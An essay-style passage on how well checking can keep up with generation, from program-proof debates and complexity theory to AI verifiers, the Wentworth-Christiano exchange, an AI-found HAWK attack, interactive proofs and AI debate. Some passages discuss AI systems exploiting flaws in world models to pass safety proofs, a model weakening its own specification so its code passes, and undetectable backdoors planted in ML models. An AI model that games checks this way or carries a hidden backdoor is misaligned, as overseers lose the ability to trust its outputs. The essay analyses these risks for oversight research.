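### DeMillo and Lipton, in 1979 and 2026

The best-known attack on formal proofs of programs is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, simplify it, generalise it and use it. They thought proofs of programs could never earn the same confidence, because they are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer submitting 300 lines to an automatic verifier and getting back 20,000 lines of proof, and predicted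 that the verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program.

CompCert shows that the prediction was too strong. In a later comment on his own 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport wrote that De Millo and colleagues had contrasted sensible engineering with a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them. De Millo and colleagues also argued that because the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, a person must at some stage make an informal step from one to the other. They were distressed to learn that anyone disputed this point, which has lasted better than the prediction.

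After OpenAI's October release, DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), arguing that a model may prove a theorem about the wrong definitions. Their example is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had no definition that excluded such solids, and mathematicians needed another century to find one.

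The danger is real, but this example is less worrying because a checker might have helped mathematicians find the problem sooner. If a formal definition of a polyhedron had included the picture frame, Euler's formula would have been false, and a sound checker would have rejected every proof of it.

DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker, which is a fair question given the kernel bugs of 2026. But their list of what a reader must trust starts with the language model's reasoning, which is outside the trusted base. If the model reasons badly, the kernel rejects the proof. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as evidence that its automated process is fragile. According to Buzzard, the three papers that OpenAI retracted over a sign error had no Lean code, so their retraction is better evidence for checking than against it.

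Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, because a proof's value lies in the ideas other people can take from it. This is largely true for a mathematician looking for new techniques, but someone who only needs to know whether a theorem holds can still use the result. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a middle position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that people have verified in Lean, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority and doesn't count such a claim as something he knows until he has studied it.

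*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) seems about right in its assessment of the 1979 paper. Acceptance is social, as De Millo and colleagues said, but they were wrong about what people would end up debating. They now argue about the formal statement, which is usually short enough to discuss.

### Whether a specification costs as much as the code

When the answer is a program, its specification may be long. De Millo and colleagues claimed that the specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves. They mention the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. A complete specification would need every rate, so it would be close to a second copy of the program. Its writer could mistype a rate as easily as the programmer could.

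Sorting, at the other extreme, needs a specification with only two conditions: the output is in increasing order, and it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. These conditions cover every sorting method, however complicated. Both are necessary; without the second, a program that always returns an empty list would count as correct. *Fetzer*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, describes the limiting case, in which the specification has no conditions and every program is provably correct.

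Operating systems fall somewhere in between. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, meets a specification of about 4,900 lines. Although the specification was more than half as long as the code, it took about four months of one person's time, compared with more than two years for designing and writing the system. The proof took by far the most work, around 20 person-years. So the claim that writing a specification is as big a job as writing the code was roughly right about length in this case but wrong about effort.

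AI has changed these proportions by making proofs easier to produce. In 2025, *VERINA*, by Ye and colleagues, tested models on 189 programming tasks. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of them, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a valid proof for only 3.6%. Later that year, *A benchmark for vericoding*, by Bursuc and colleagues, gave models the specification and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. Models have since produced proofs with millions of lines, so the specification increasingly limits what people can verify.

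*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) shows how useful a single good specification can be. Consensus protocols let several computers, called replicas, agree on the order of commands even when some of them fail. Experts specified the safety properties, including linearizability, which requires the system to behave as if one computer had handled the commands one at a time. An AI system called AI-GREEMENT then wrote formal models of protocols and tried to prove that they have these properties, work that had often taken people several months.

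It found that a published protocol, EPaxos Revisited, lets replicas execute conflicting commands in opposite orders. If one replica sets x to 1 and then 2, and another sets it to 2 and then 1, they end up with different values of x. The experts didn't need a new definition of safety for each protocol. But the AI system writes the model of the protocol, and a proof about an inaccurate model provides little evidence about the software that companies run.

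It also matters that the experts fixed the safety properties beforehand. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that comparing a program with its specification is informative only if the two are independent. When a program fails, developers often change the specification based on what they have learned about the program. A model that writes both could weaken the specification until its code passes.

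### Specifications that models write

Language models already write many of the tests and answer keys that developers use to grade other models. Chen, Chen and colleagues reported in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026) that models are much better at judging one answer than at listing all the acceptable ones.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave models a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. Both tasks were scored with F1, which penalises wrong inclusions as well as omissions and equals 1 for a perfect result. If five words fit the rule and a model lists three of them and nothing else, its F1 is 0.75. From the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to the one with 72 billion, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

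The gap was larger for code. Models that judged programs fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The models had invented requirements that the task didn't contain. Omissions are also hard to catch in review, because the reviewer has no entry to challenge. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

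Other results from Chen and colleagues are more encouraging for formal specifications. When they asked the models for the word rule as a short program instead of a list, F1 rose to about 0.99. But the prompt had already stated that rule precisely, whereas most specifications start from ordinary prose. The main experiments also made the models answer immediately. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap on word lists fell from 0.259 to 0.008, but reasoning did not reliably improve test suites.

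One remedy is to discard any test suite that rejects a program known to be correct. This cut wrongful rejections from 58–92% to at most 5%, but only 5% to 39% of the suites survived. The models had mostly chosen useful inputs but miscalculated the expected outputs. Replacing those outputs with ones from a correct program yielded 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites. Both methods need a correct program, which nobody has yet for a new problem.

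### Proofs about airports

Fetzer's original argument, in *Program verification* (1988), was that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about running programs, which are physical causes. A chip may fail even if the proof is correct, so no proof can completely guarantee how a program will perform.

Many computer scientists were furious with Fetzer. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused him of misrepresenting the goals of the field, which had never promised an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer refutes only people who want verification to replace testing completely. Some people did want that. McCarthy wrote in 1989 that the goal was to eliminate testing a program on cases. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*,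 quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare as saying that, in principle, pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it.

Barwise answered that every proof about a physical thing is really a proof about a mathematical model of it. Engineers have the same problem with bridges, and they use mathematics anyway. The important question is how well the model fits, and Barwise thought models of computers fit better than most because people design computers and know how they work.

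McCarthy considered a program that also deals with things people understand less well, one that controls landings at an airport. One specification, which covers only inputs and outputs, is that the program must not clear an aircraft to land until it has received a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. Proving this requires assumptions about the outside world, for example that the sensors work, the pilots obey, and no aircraft lands without using the system.

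Two recent proposals would apply the checking strategy to AI systems that act in the world. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems run only code that comes with a proof that it meets human-written requirements, on hardware that enforces this rule. An AI could write the code and find the proof, and people would not need to understand either. This is essentially proof-carrying code on a much larger scale.

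David Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), made the assumptions about the world an explicit part of the design. Their framework has three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which provides a proof or other certificate that the system meets the specification. The guarantee has the form

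for every course of events that the world model allows, the safety specification holds.

The guarantee doesn't cover events that the world model rules out. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a collision is at most one in a million per landing, as long as every aircraft uses the system. If one landing in 10,000 involves an aircraft with a broken radio, the proof supports only an overall bound of about one in 10,000. A stronger proof wouldn't help, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from landings that violate the assumption.

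An untrusted generator makes this problem worse. An AI system that searches for plans with a valid safety proof may find plans that pass because the world model is wrong, whereas the landing program did not search for gaps in McCarthy's assumptions. The more plans the system can search through, the more accurate the world model has to be. One partial safeguard is to compare the world model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a simple fallback when they disagree. This works only if the disagreement appears before the harm occurs.

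The proposals are therefore most convincing for properties of computers. Necula and Lee's safety proofs for packet filters needed a model of a processor and a definition of which memory a program may access, and both were precise. A proof that a new drug is harmless would need a sufficiently accurate model of the human body and a vetted formal definition of harm, and neither exists.

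## Claims that have no short certificate

A claim that something never happens, such as that a drug never harms anyone, can be hard to check even when every word in it has an exact definition. If a program meant to add two 64-bit numbers has a bug, anyone can confirm it by running the program on one pair that it adds wrongly and checking the sum. Showing by testing that the program has no bug would require trying all 2¹²⁸ pairs, which would take about 10²² years at a billion pairs a second. The blog post *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

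An input on which a program fails is a certificate that the program has a flaw. To say that a program has no flaw is to claim that it works on every input. That claim may still have a short certificate, such as a proof about the program's code, but some claims of this kind may have none.

### What NP ≠ coNP would mean

A coNP problem is one whose "no" answers have short certificates. Reversing the question in any NP problem gives a coNP problem. For example, "Do some of these 50 numbers add up to the target?" is in NP because a list of the right numbers certifies a "yes". The reversed question, "Does every selection from these 50 numbers miss the target?", is in coNP because the same list now certifies a "no".

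A claim that no selection adds up to the target sometimes has a short certificate. If all 50 numbers are even and the target is odd, a checker only needs to look at 51 last digits. But nobody has found a type of certificate that is short and exists for every set of numbers without a solution. Most complexity theorists think there isn't one, which amounts to believing that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, then for any sound polynomial-time checker and any polynomial limit on certificate length, some set of numbers has no solution and no certificate within the limit that the checker would accept.

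Most research on this question uses logical formulas instead of sums. A *tautology* is a formula that is true however its variables are set, such as "a or not a". Any tautology can be proved by checking every setting, but 50 variables have 2⁵⁰ settings. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) adds that ruling out such a system would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time procedure could answer every NP question, and swapping its "yes" and "no" would answer every coNP question too, so NP and coNP would be the same class. However, P ≠ NP could be true while NP = coNP, in which case solutions would be hard to find but their absence would always have a short certificate.

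Nobody knows how to rule out short proofs in all proof systems at once, so theorists try to do it for stronger and stronger systems. *Simple Hard Instances for Low-Depth Algebraic Proofs* (2022) calls this plan Cook's Programme. In 1985 Armin Haken dealt with *resolution*, whose only rule is to conclude "b or c" from "a or b" and "not a or c". He proved that resolution proofs of formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes grow exponentially with n. Systems that can count have short proofs of the same formulas, so a claim may seem to lack a short certificate only because people are using the wrong system. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák defined an optimal proof system as one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other, and *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) continues their work. If theorists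 had an optimal system, they would need to rule out short proofs only in that one.

These results concern certificates that a verifier simply reads. A verifier that can question whoever supplies the answer can check many more claims.

### Does it halt, and is this a proof that it halts?

A program of about ten lines can go through all positive whole numbers a, b and c and all exponents n above 2, stopping if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The program never stops, but proving that is equivalent to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

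The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program stops. Turing's proof that no procedure can solve it is short. If a procedure H always gave the right answer, one could write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is "it stops", and stops if H's answer is "it runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

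Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost everything a user might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a procedure could decide whether a program returns 0 on every input. To find out whether some program P stops, one could write a new program that runs P and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 on every input exactly when P stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem.

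Both theorems are about procedures that must handle every program, so they don't rule out understanding any particular program. A checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls is easy to write, and everything it accepts will halt. It is sound but incomplete, because it rejects many programs that halt.

Checking a proof that a program halts is much easier than deciding whether the program halts. A proof checker goes through the steps one at a time and always finishes. If a program does halt, the number of steps it takes is always a certificate, but checking that number means running the program, which may be impractical. No computer will finish running a program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰, though a proof that it halts takes only a few lines.

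Every tautology has a proof, even if it is exponentially long, but the claim that a program never stops can be true and still have no proof of any length that a given sound checker accepts. Suppose some sound checker had a certificate for every program that never stops. One could then settle the halting problem by running a program while trying every possible certificate that it never stops. Eventually, either the program would stop or the checker would accept a certificate. No algorithm can settle the halting problem, so every sound checker must lack a certificate for some program that runs forever.

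### Universal claims that do have certificates

To say that an answer is the best possible is to make a claim about every other answer, and some claims like this are very easy to certify. Consider the problem

maximise x + y
subject to x + 2y ≤ 4, 3x + y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0.

This is a *linear program*, because the quantity to maximise is a sum of multiples of the variables and each condition bounds such a sum. Suppose someone proposes x = 8/5 and y = 6/5, which gives x + y = 14/5. The point satisfies the conditions, since 8/5 + 12/5 = 4 and 24/5 + 6/5 = 6. But infinitely many other points also satisfy them, so testing points one by one can't show that this one gives the largest x + y.

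The certificate consists of two weights, 2/5 and 1/5. Multiplying x + 2y ≤ 4 by 2/5 and 3x + y ≤ 6 by 1/5, and adding the results, gives

(2/5)(x + 2y) + (1/5)(3x + y) ≤ 8/5 + 6/5.

The left side simplifies to x + y and the right side to 14/5. So every allowed point has x + y ≤ 14/5, and the proposed point is the best. The checker must also confirm that neither weight is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

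No weights would support the claim that the maximum is 2, reached at x = 2 and y = 0. The method is complete as well as sound because, by the duality theorem of linear programming, every linear program that has a maximum has weights that certify it.

*Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets* (Edmonds, 1965) described this kind of certificate before anyone had defined NP, under the name "principle of the absolute supervisor". A supervisor asks an assistant for the best solution and for information that makes it easy to verify that it is the best. Edmonds noted that finding this information might still be extremely hard for the assistant.

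One case of Edmonds's theorem concerns splitting the edges of a network into groups so that no group contains a closed loop. Two groups are not enough for K₅, the five-vertex network from the planarity test. A group without loops can have at most four edges on five vertices, so two groups hold at most eight, and K₅ has ten. Edmonds proved that whenever k groups are too few, some part of the network has more edges than k loop-free groups can hold on its vertices. In a network with a million vertices, the assistant might have to search hard for that part, but the supervisor only has to count its vertices and edges.

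A claim that a number is prime is also universal, because it means that no whole number between 1 and that number divides it. But Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. Someone who needs the factors of RSA-896 to be prime can therefore ask for a certificate for each factor as well.

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every town on a map and returns to the start. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. To prove that a tour of at most 1,000 km exists, it is enough to give the tour, and a checker can add up its 20 distances. Nobody has found a kind of short certificate that works for every true claim that no shorter tour exists. If such certificates always existed, NP would equal coNP, because the decision version of the problem is NP-complete.

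On some maps, it is easier to prove that a tour is the shortest. A tour uses two roads at every town, so its length is at least half the sum of every town's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For four towns at the corners of a square with 1 km sides, this lower bound is 4 km. The tour around the square is also 4 km long, so it must be the shortest. The bound is far too low for two groups of three towns, with towns 1 km apart within each group and 100 km between the groups. It gives 6 km, but every tour must cross the gap at least twice and is therefore longer than 200 km.

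One can repair the bound by adding the condition that the tour must cross the gap, then using weights as in the linear program. In 2009, researchers used many such conditions and a search through cases to certify that a tour of 85,900 points was optimal. But nobody has proved that a manageable number of conditions is always enough.

### Wentworth and Christiano on whether checking is easier

In the forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking is not always easier than finding. His counterexample comes from the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Wentworth also objects to the way people often use P and NP to support the belief that checking is easier. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy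 to check, so the belief reduces to the claim that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people get the intuition that verification is easier than generation from experience, such as finding that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and not from complexity theory. He thought that the halting example compared an easy case of generation with the hardest cases of verification, and that a pile of sand could illustrate the same thing. Someone who has to make a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. Verifying a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the user can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who receives a program that may or may not halt can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

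Rejecting solutions that are hard to check works well when there are plenty of acceptable alternatives. One commenter gave the example of websites that require posts to be written in Markdown, a simple formatting language, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless. The site loses little by refusing HTML. This approach works less well when the only available solution is hard to check, because rejecting it may leave the user with nothing.

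Wentworth also argued that a checker has to work on whatever it receives, and an adversary will look for the input that fools it. In his view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either. He thought that delegating work to an AI system requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not near certainty.

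Christiano accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. He proposed that other AI systems search for flaws and people check their reports, since a vulnerability is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once reported. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that would be really hard to confirm.

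A commenter pointed out that this plan of fixing reported problems one after another gives no way to know when to stop, because a lack of new reports doesn't certify that no problems remain. Wentworth added that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. He also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't recognise a mistake in an argument when a lawyer points it out. That evidence is weak too, since juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as misunderstanding or ignoring the criteria.

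Christiano replied that people can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and that in software they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. This is better evidence than either side's intuition, but it concerns flaws that someone pointed out, and Wentworth was more worried about flaws that nobody reports.

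Wentworth developed this worry in a June 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He thinks that most things in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, have defects that make his life worse and would have been worth fixing. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the defects. A commenter objected that people still gain enormously from buying things instead of making them. Both can be right, because checking a keyboard well may be hard but still much easier than building one.

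Another commenter on that post gave what may be the best reason why generating can be easier than checking. Someone who writes code can stick to techniques they understand, but someone who checks another person's code may encounter techniques they don't.

### Theorems and bets

One comment on Wentworth's first post defends the slogan with a theorem that, for any yes-or-no problem, checking a proof is never harder than finding one if we may choose any sound and complete proof system. Suppose an algorithm A finds a proof in one such system whenever one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none. In another system, every proof can be blank and the checker can decide by running A. Checking in that system is no harder than finding a proof was in the first.

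The argument is correct and is essentially the proof that P is contained in NP. But it doesn't help someone who distrusts the generator, because the new checker contains A, and A must now be correct. A large neural network that usually finds proofs would not meet that requirement.

In the halting example, checking is harder than generating only because the writer of the program withholds a certificate, namely the reason why the program halts. The same is true of RSA numbers. Someone who receives only the number, without the primes that RSA Security multiplied, has no known easy way to verify that it has exactly two prime factors. With the primes, the check takes only a multiplication and two primality tests.

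The main claims in the debate have different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| No procedure decides for every program whether it halts | Theorem |
| With a free choice of proof system, checking is never harder than finding | Theorem, but the checker may have to contain the finder |
| No proof system has short proofs of all tautologies | Unproved, and equivalent to NP ≠ coNP |
| A generator can usually supply an answer that is clearly right | Bet about practice |
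| A reported flaw is usually easy to confirm | Bet about practice |
| Someone will find and report the flaws that matter | Bet about practice |

Complexity theory can't settle the bets, because they depend on which problems people actually have, who is looking for flaws, and how good they are at finding them.

### Two years of review and sixty hours

Cryptography is a good place to test the last two bets, because experts there spend years trying to break each other's work. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in June 2023 to a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the schemes still in contention.

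A signature scheme is secure if no practical attack on it exists. A working attack certifies that a scheme is insecure, but nobody can yet certify that one is secure, because a proof that no polynomial-time attack exists would also prove P ≠ NP. The evidence for the security of HAWK, a signature scheme, was that capable people had tried to break it and failed.

They even knew what a certificate of weakness might look like. HAWK's security depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in their paper *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry of this lattice, called a nontrivial automorphism, could recover the secret key much faster, which would halve the number of security bits. A scheme with n bits of security takes about 2ⁿ steps to break, so halving n reduces the number of steps to its square root. But van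 Gent and Pulles had no practical way to find such a symmetry, and they wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation to find, develop and verify the attack, and the researcher who worked with it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The model nearly missed the attack. Two copies of it investigated the key idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work.

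The attack finds the symmetry by searching for short vectors in a related lattice and uses van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the key. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that breaking HAWK-512, one of the proposed versions, takes 2¹⁰⁸ operations instead of 2¹⁵⁰. That is about four trillion times fewer, but still far too many to carry out. The attack recovers a secret key for HAWK-256, a smaller version, in a few hours on a single server.

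Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, so they had weeks to check it before Anthropic published it on 28 July 2026. They withdrew the scheme the next day. According to HAWK's website, doubling the size of its parameters would have made it uncompetitive with other schemes.

The episode supports Christiano's view that a reported flaw is easy to confirm. Anyone with a server can generate a random key and check whether the attack recovers it. The episode also supports Wentworth's worry about flaws that nobody reports. The design was public, specialists had good reason to attack it, and they had known for a year which symmetry to look for, but their failure to find a faster attack was still poor evidence that none existed. The evidence for the other eight schemes in NIST's third round is of the same kind, though AI systems can now add their own failed attempts to it.

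Anthropic's second result is less favourable to Christiano. The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones, but it requires encrypting about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it and people had to check the mathematics instead. The model took about a week to find the attack, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A reported flaw is easy to confirm when someone can demonstrate it, but otherwise it needs a mathematical proof.

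### Planted flaws

HAWK's weakness was accidental, but an untrusted supplier might hide one deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant certain flaws in a model that no efficient procedure can detect. This limits Christiano's plan to have other AI systems search for flaws, because those systems are also efficient procedures in this sense. If the assumptions hold, even a very capable system's failure to find a flaw would not rule out one of this kind.

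One can sometimes remove a flaw without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their methods develop the idea behind Blum and Kannan's program checkers.

Multiplication by a fixed number modulo N is a simple example. The checker used a random r to detect a wrong answer at x, and the same equation can also correct one. The user asks the model about x + r and about r, then subtracts the second answer from the first. If both answers are right, the result is the right answer for x, even if the supplier planted an error there. Each question is completely random, so a model that is right on nearly all inputs will usually answer both correctly. Repeating this with fresh values of r and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely, though the user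 never learns whether the model contained a planted flaw.

The user must know in advance that the right answers follow such a rule, at least approximately. Goldwasser and Shafer's team have methods for several families of functions, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for deciding which loan applicants will repay or which photographs contain a cat.

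## Checking by questioning the prover

Someone who claims that two brands of cola taste different can't write down a certificate, but a sceptic can still test the claim. The sceptic secretly tosses a coin to decide which cola to pour, asks the claimant which one it is, and does this 20 times. If the two taste the same, the chance of 20 right answers is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A verifier can also use random questions to check mathematical claims that have no known short certificate.

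Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this kind of check in 1985 as the *interactive proof*. A prover, which may lie and may have unlimited computing power, exchanges messages with a verifier, which runs in polynomial time and can make random choices. Completeness and soundness need to hold only with high probability. In MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), the verifier must accept a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 2/3, and accept a false claim from any prover with probability at most 1/3. The exact thresholds don't matter, because repeating the conversation and taking the majority result makes errors arbitrarily rare. The verifier needs randomness because a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript would be an ordinary NP certificate.

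### What IP = PSPACE covers

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, because a program can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that the class IP, the problems with interactive proofs, is exactly PSPACE.

When Go is played on an n × n board with a limit on moves that grows polynomially with n, a program can determine whether the first player can force a win by going through every possible game, keeping only the current one in memory. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. The obvious certificate is a winning strategy, but it is exponentially long because it must contain a reply to every possible move by the opponent. Shamir's theorem shows that a prover can still convince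 a polynomial-time verifier that the first player can force a win. The theorem also covers claims such as "no selection from these 50 numbers adds up to the target".

### The sum-check protocol, modulo 17

Shamir's proof builds on the *sum-check protocol* of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The protocol lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over all inputs made of 0s and 1s without adding up the terms.

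Consider g(x, y) = xy + 2x, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 2 and 3, and their sum is 5. A prover who claims this sum can convince the verifier as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over y only, leaving x open. Since g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 2x + 3x, the prover sends 5x.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 + 5 = 5, which matches the claim. It then picks a random x, say 4. The prover's formula gives 20, which is 3 modulo 17, so the prover is now claiming that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 3.
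3. The prover sends g(4, y), which is 4y + 8.
4. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 8 + 12 = 20, or 3, which matches again. It picks a random y, say 5, and the formula gives 28, or 11.
5. The verifier computes g(4, 5) itself. It gets 20 + 8 = 28, or 11, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. Sending 5x would fail at once because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so the prover must send a formula whose values add up to 6, such as 6x. Two different straight lines modulo 17 agree at no more than one point, and 6x agrees with 5x only at x = 0. If the verifier picks x = 4, the prover has to defend the value 24, which is 7 modulo 17, when the true value is 3, so the next formula must be false too. The prover might send 8y + 8, which passes the check because 8 + 16 = 24. At y = 5 this formula gives 48, which is 14 modulo 17. The verifier computes the correct value,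 11, and rejects the claim.

A false claim passes only if one of the verifier's random picks lands where a false line crosses the true one. The chance of this is at most 1/17 in each round, so a false claim passes the whole check with probability at most 2/17. For a polynomial with m variables, each appearing to a power of at most d, MIT's notes prove a bound of md/p, where p is the prime modulus. With 50 variables, d = 1 and a 128-bit prime, the bound is below one in 10³⁶. The sum then has 2⁵⁰ terms, but the verifier reads only 50 short formulas and evaluates g once.

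The method applies to logic by replacing "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with a + b − ab. The resulting polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. The formula has no solution exactly when this sum is 0, provided the modulus is larger than the number of possible assignments. Shamir extended the method to statements that alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply", which describe games.

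### The prover's work

However, the honest prover may need an enormous amount of computation. In the example with 50 variables, it must add up all 2⁵⁰ terms just to produce the first message. Shamir's protocol can require even more computation. According to MIT's notes, its prover needs at least 2^(S log S) steps to prove the result of a computation that uses S bits of memory. For a program with 1,000 bits of memory, that is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, even if the program itself finishes in a second.

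In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum reduced the prover's work to a polynomial in the size of the computation. They had in mind projects such as the search for Mersenne primes, in which volunteers' computers test ranges of numbers and a dishonest volunteer could falsely report that a range contains none.

Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit whose gates are arranged in layers, with each gate combining two values from the layer below. A polynomial encodes the values in each layer. The prover states the output, and sum-check turns this claim about the top layer into a claim about the value of the next layer's polynomial at one random point. Repeating this for each layer leaves a claim about the input, which the verifier can check because it already has the input. At each step the prover sums over at most one layer's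 gates and the connections between them, so it runs in polynomial time.

The verifier's time grows almost in proportion to the length of the input. It also grows with the number of layers, but hardly at all with the number of gates. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the textbook method takes a billion multiplications. If each gate does one multiplication or addition, the circuit has only about 11 layers, one for the products and ten for adding them in pairs, so the verifier does little more than read the two million entries. But a computation in which every step needs the result of the previous one has as many layers as steps, so the verifier saves nothing. The circuit must also follow a regular pattern that the verifier can use without reading the whole circuit. Cryptographic proofs of computation avoid the limit on layers by assuming that a cheating prover has limited computing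 power.

### Debate: a second prover

This method requires an exact formula for the claim, because the verifier in sum-check evaluates a polynomial at points such as x = 4, which correspond to neither "true" nor "false". A lawyer can judge whether a contract clause is fair, but that judgement provides no polynomial to evaluate at 4. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult a black box, such as a human judge.

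In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a competing prover, instead of algebra, to check a prover's answers. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which system wins, and both are trained to win.

Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. She must also state how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, she is claiming one prime too many in the upper half, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that her counts add up and tests that number for primality. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count from the start, because then Bob has no false count to point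 to.

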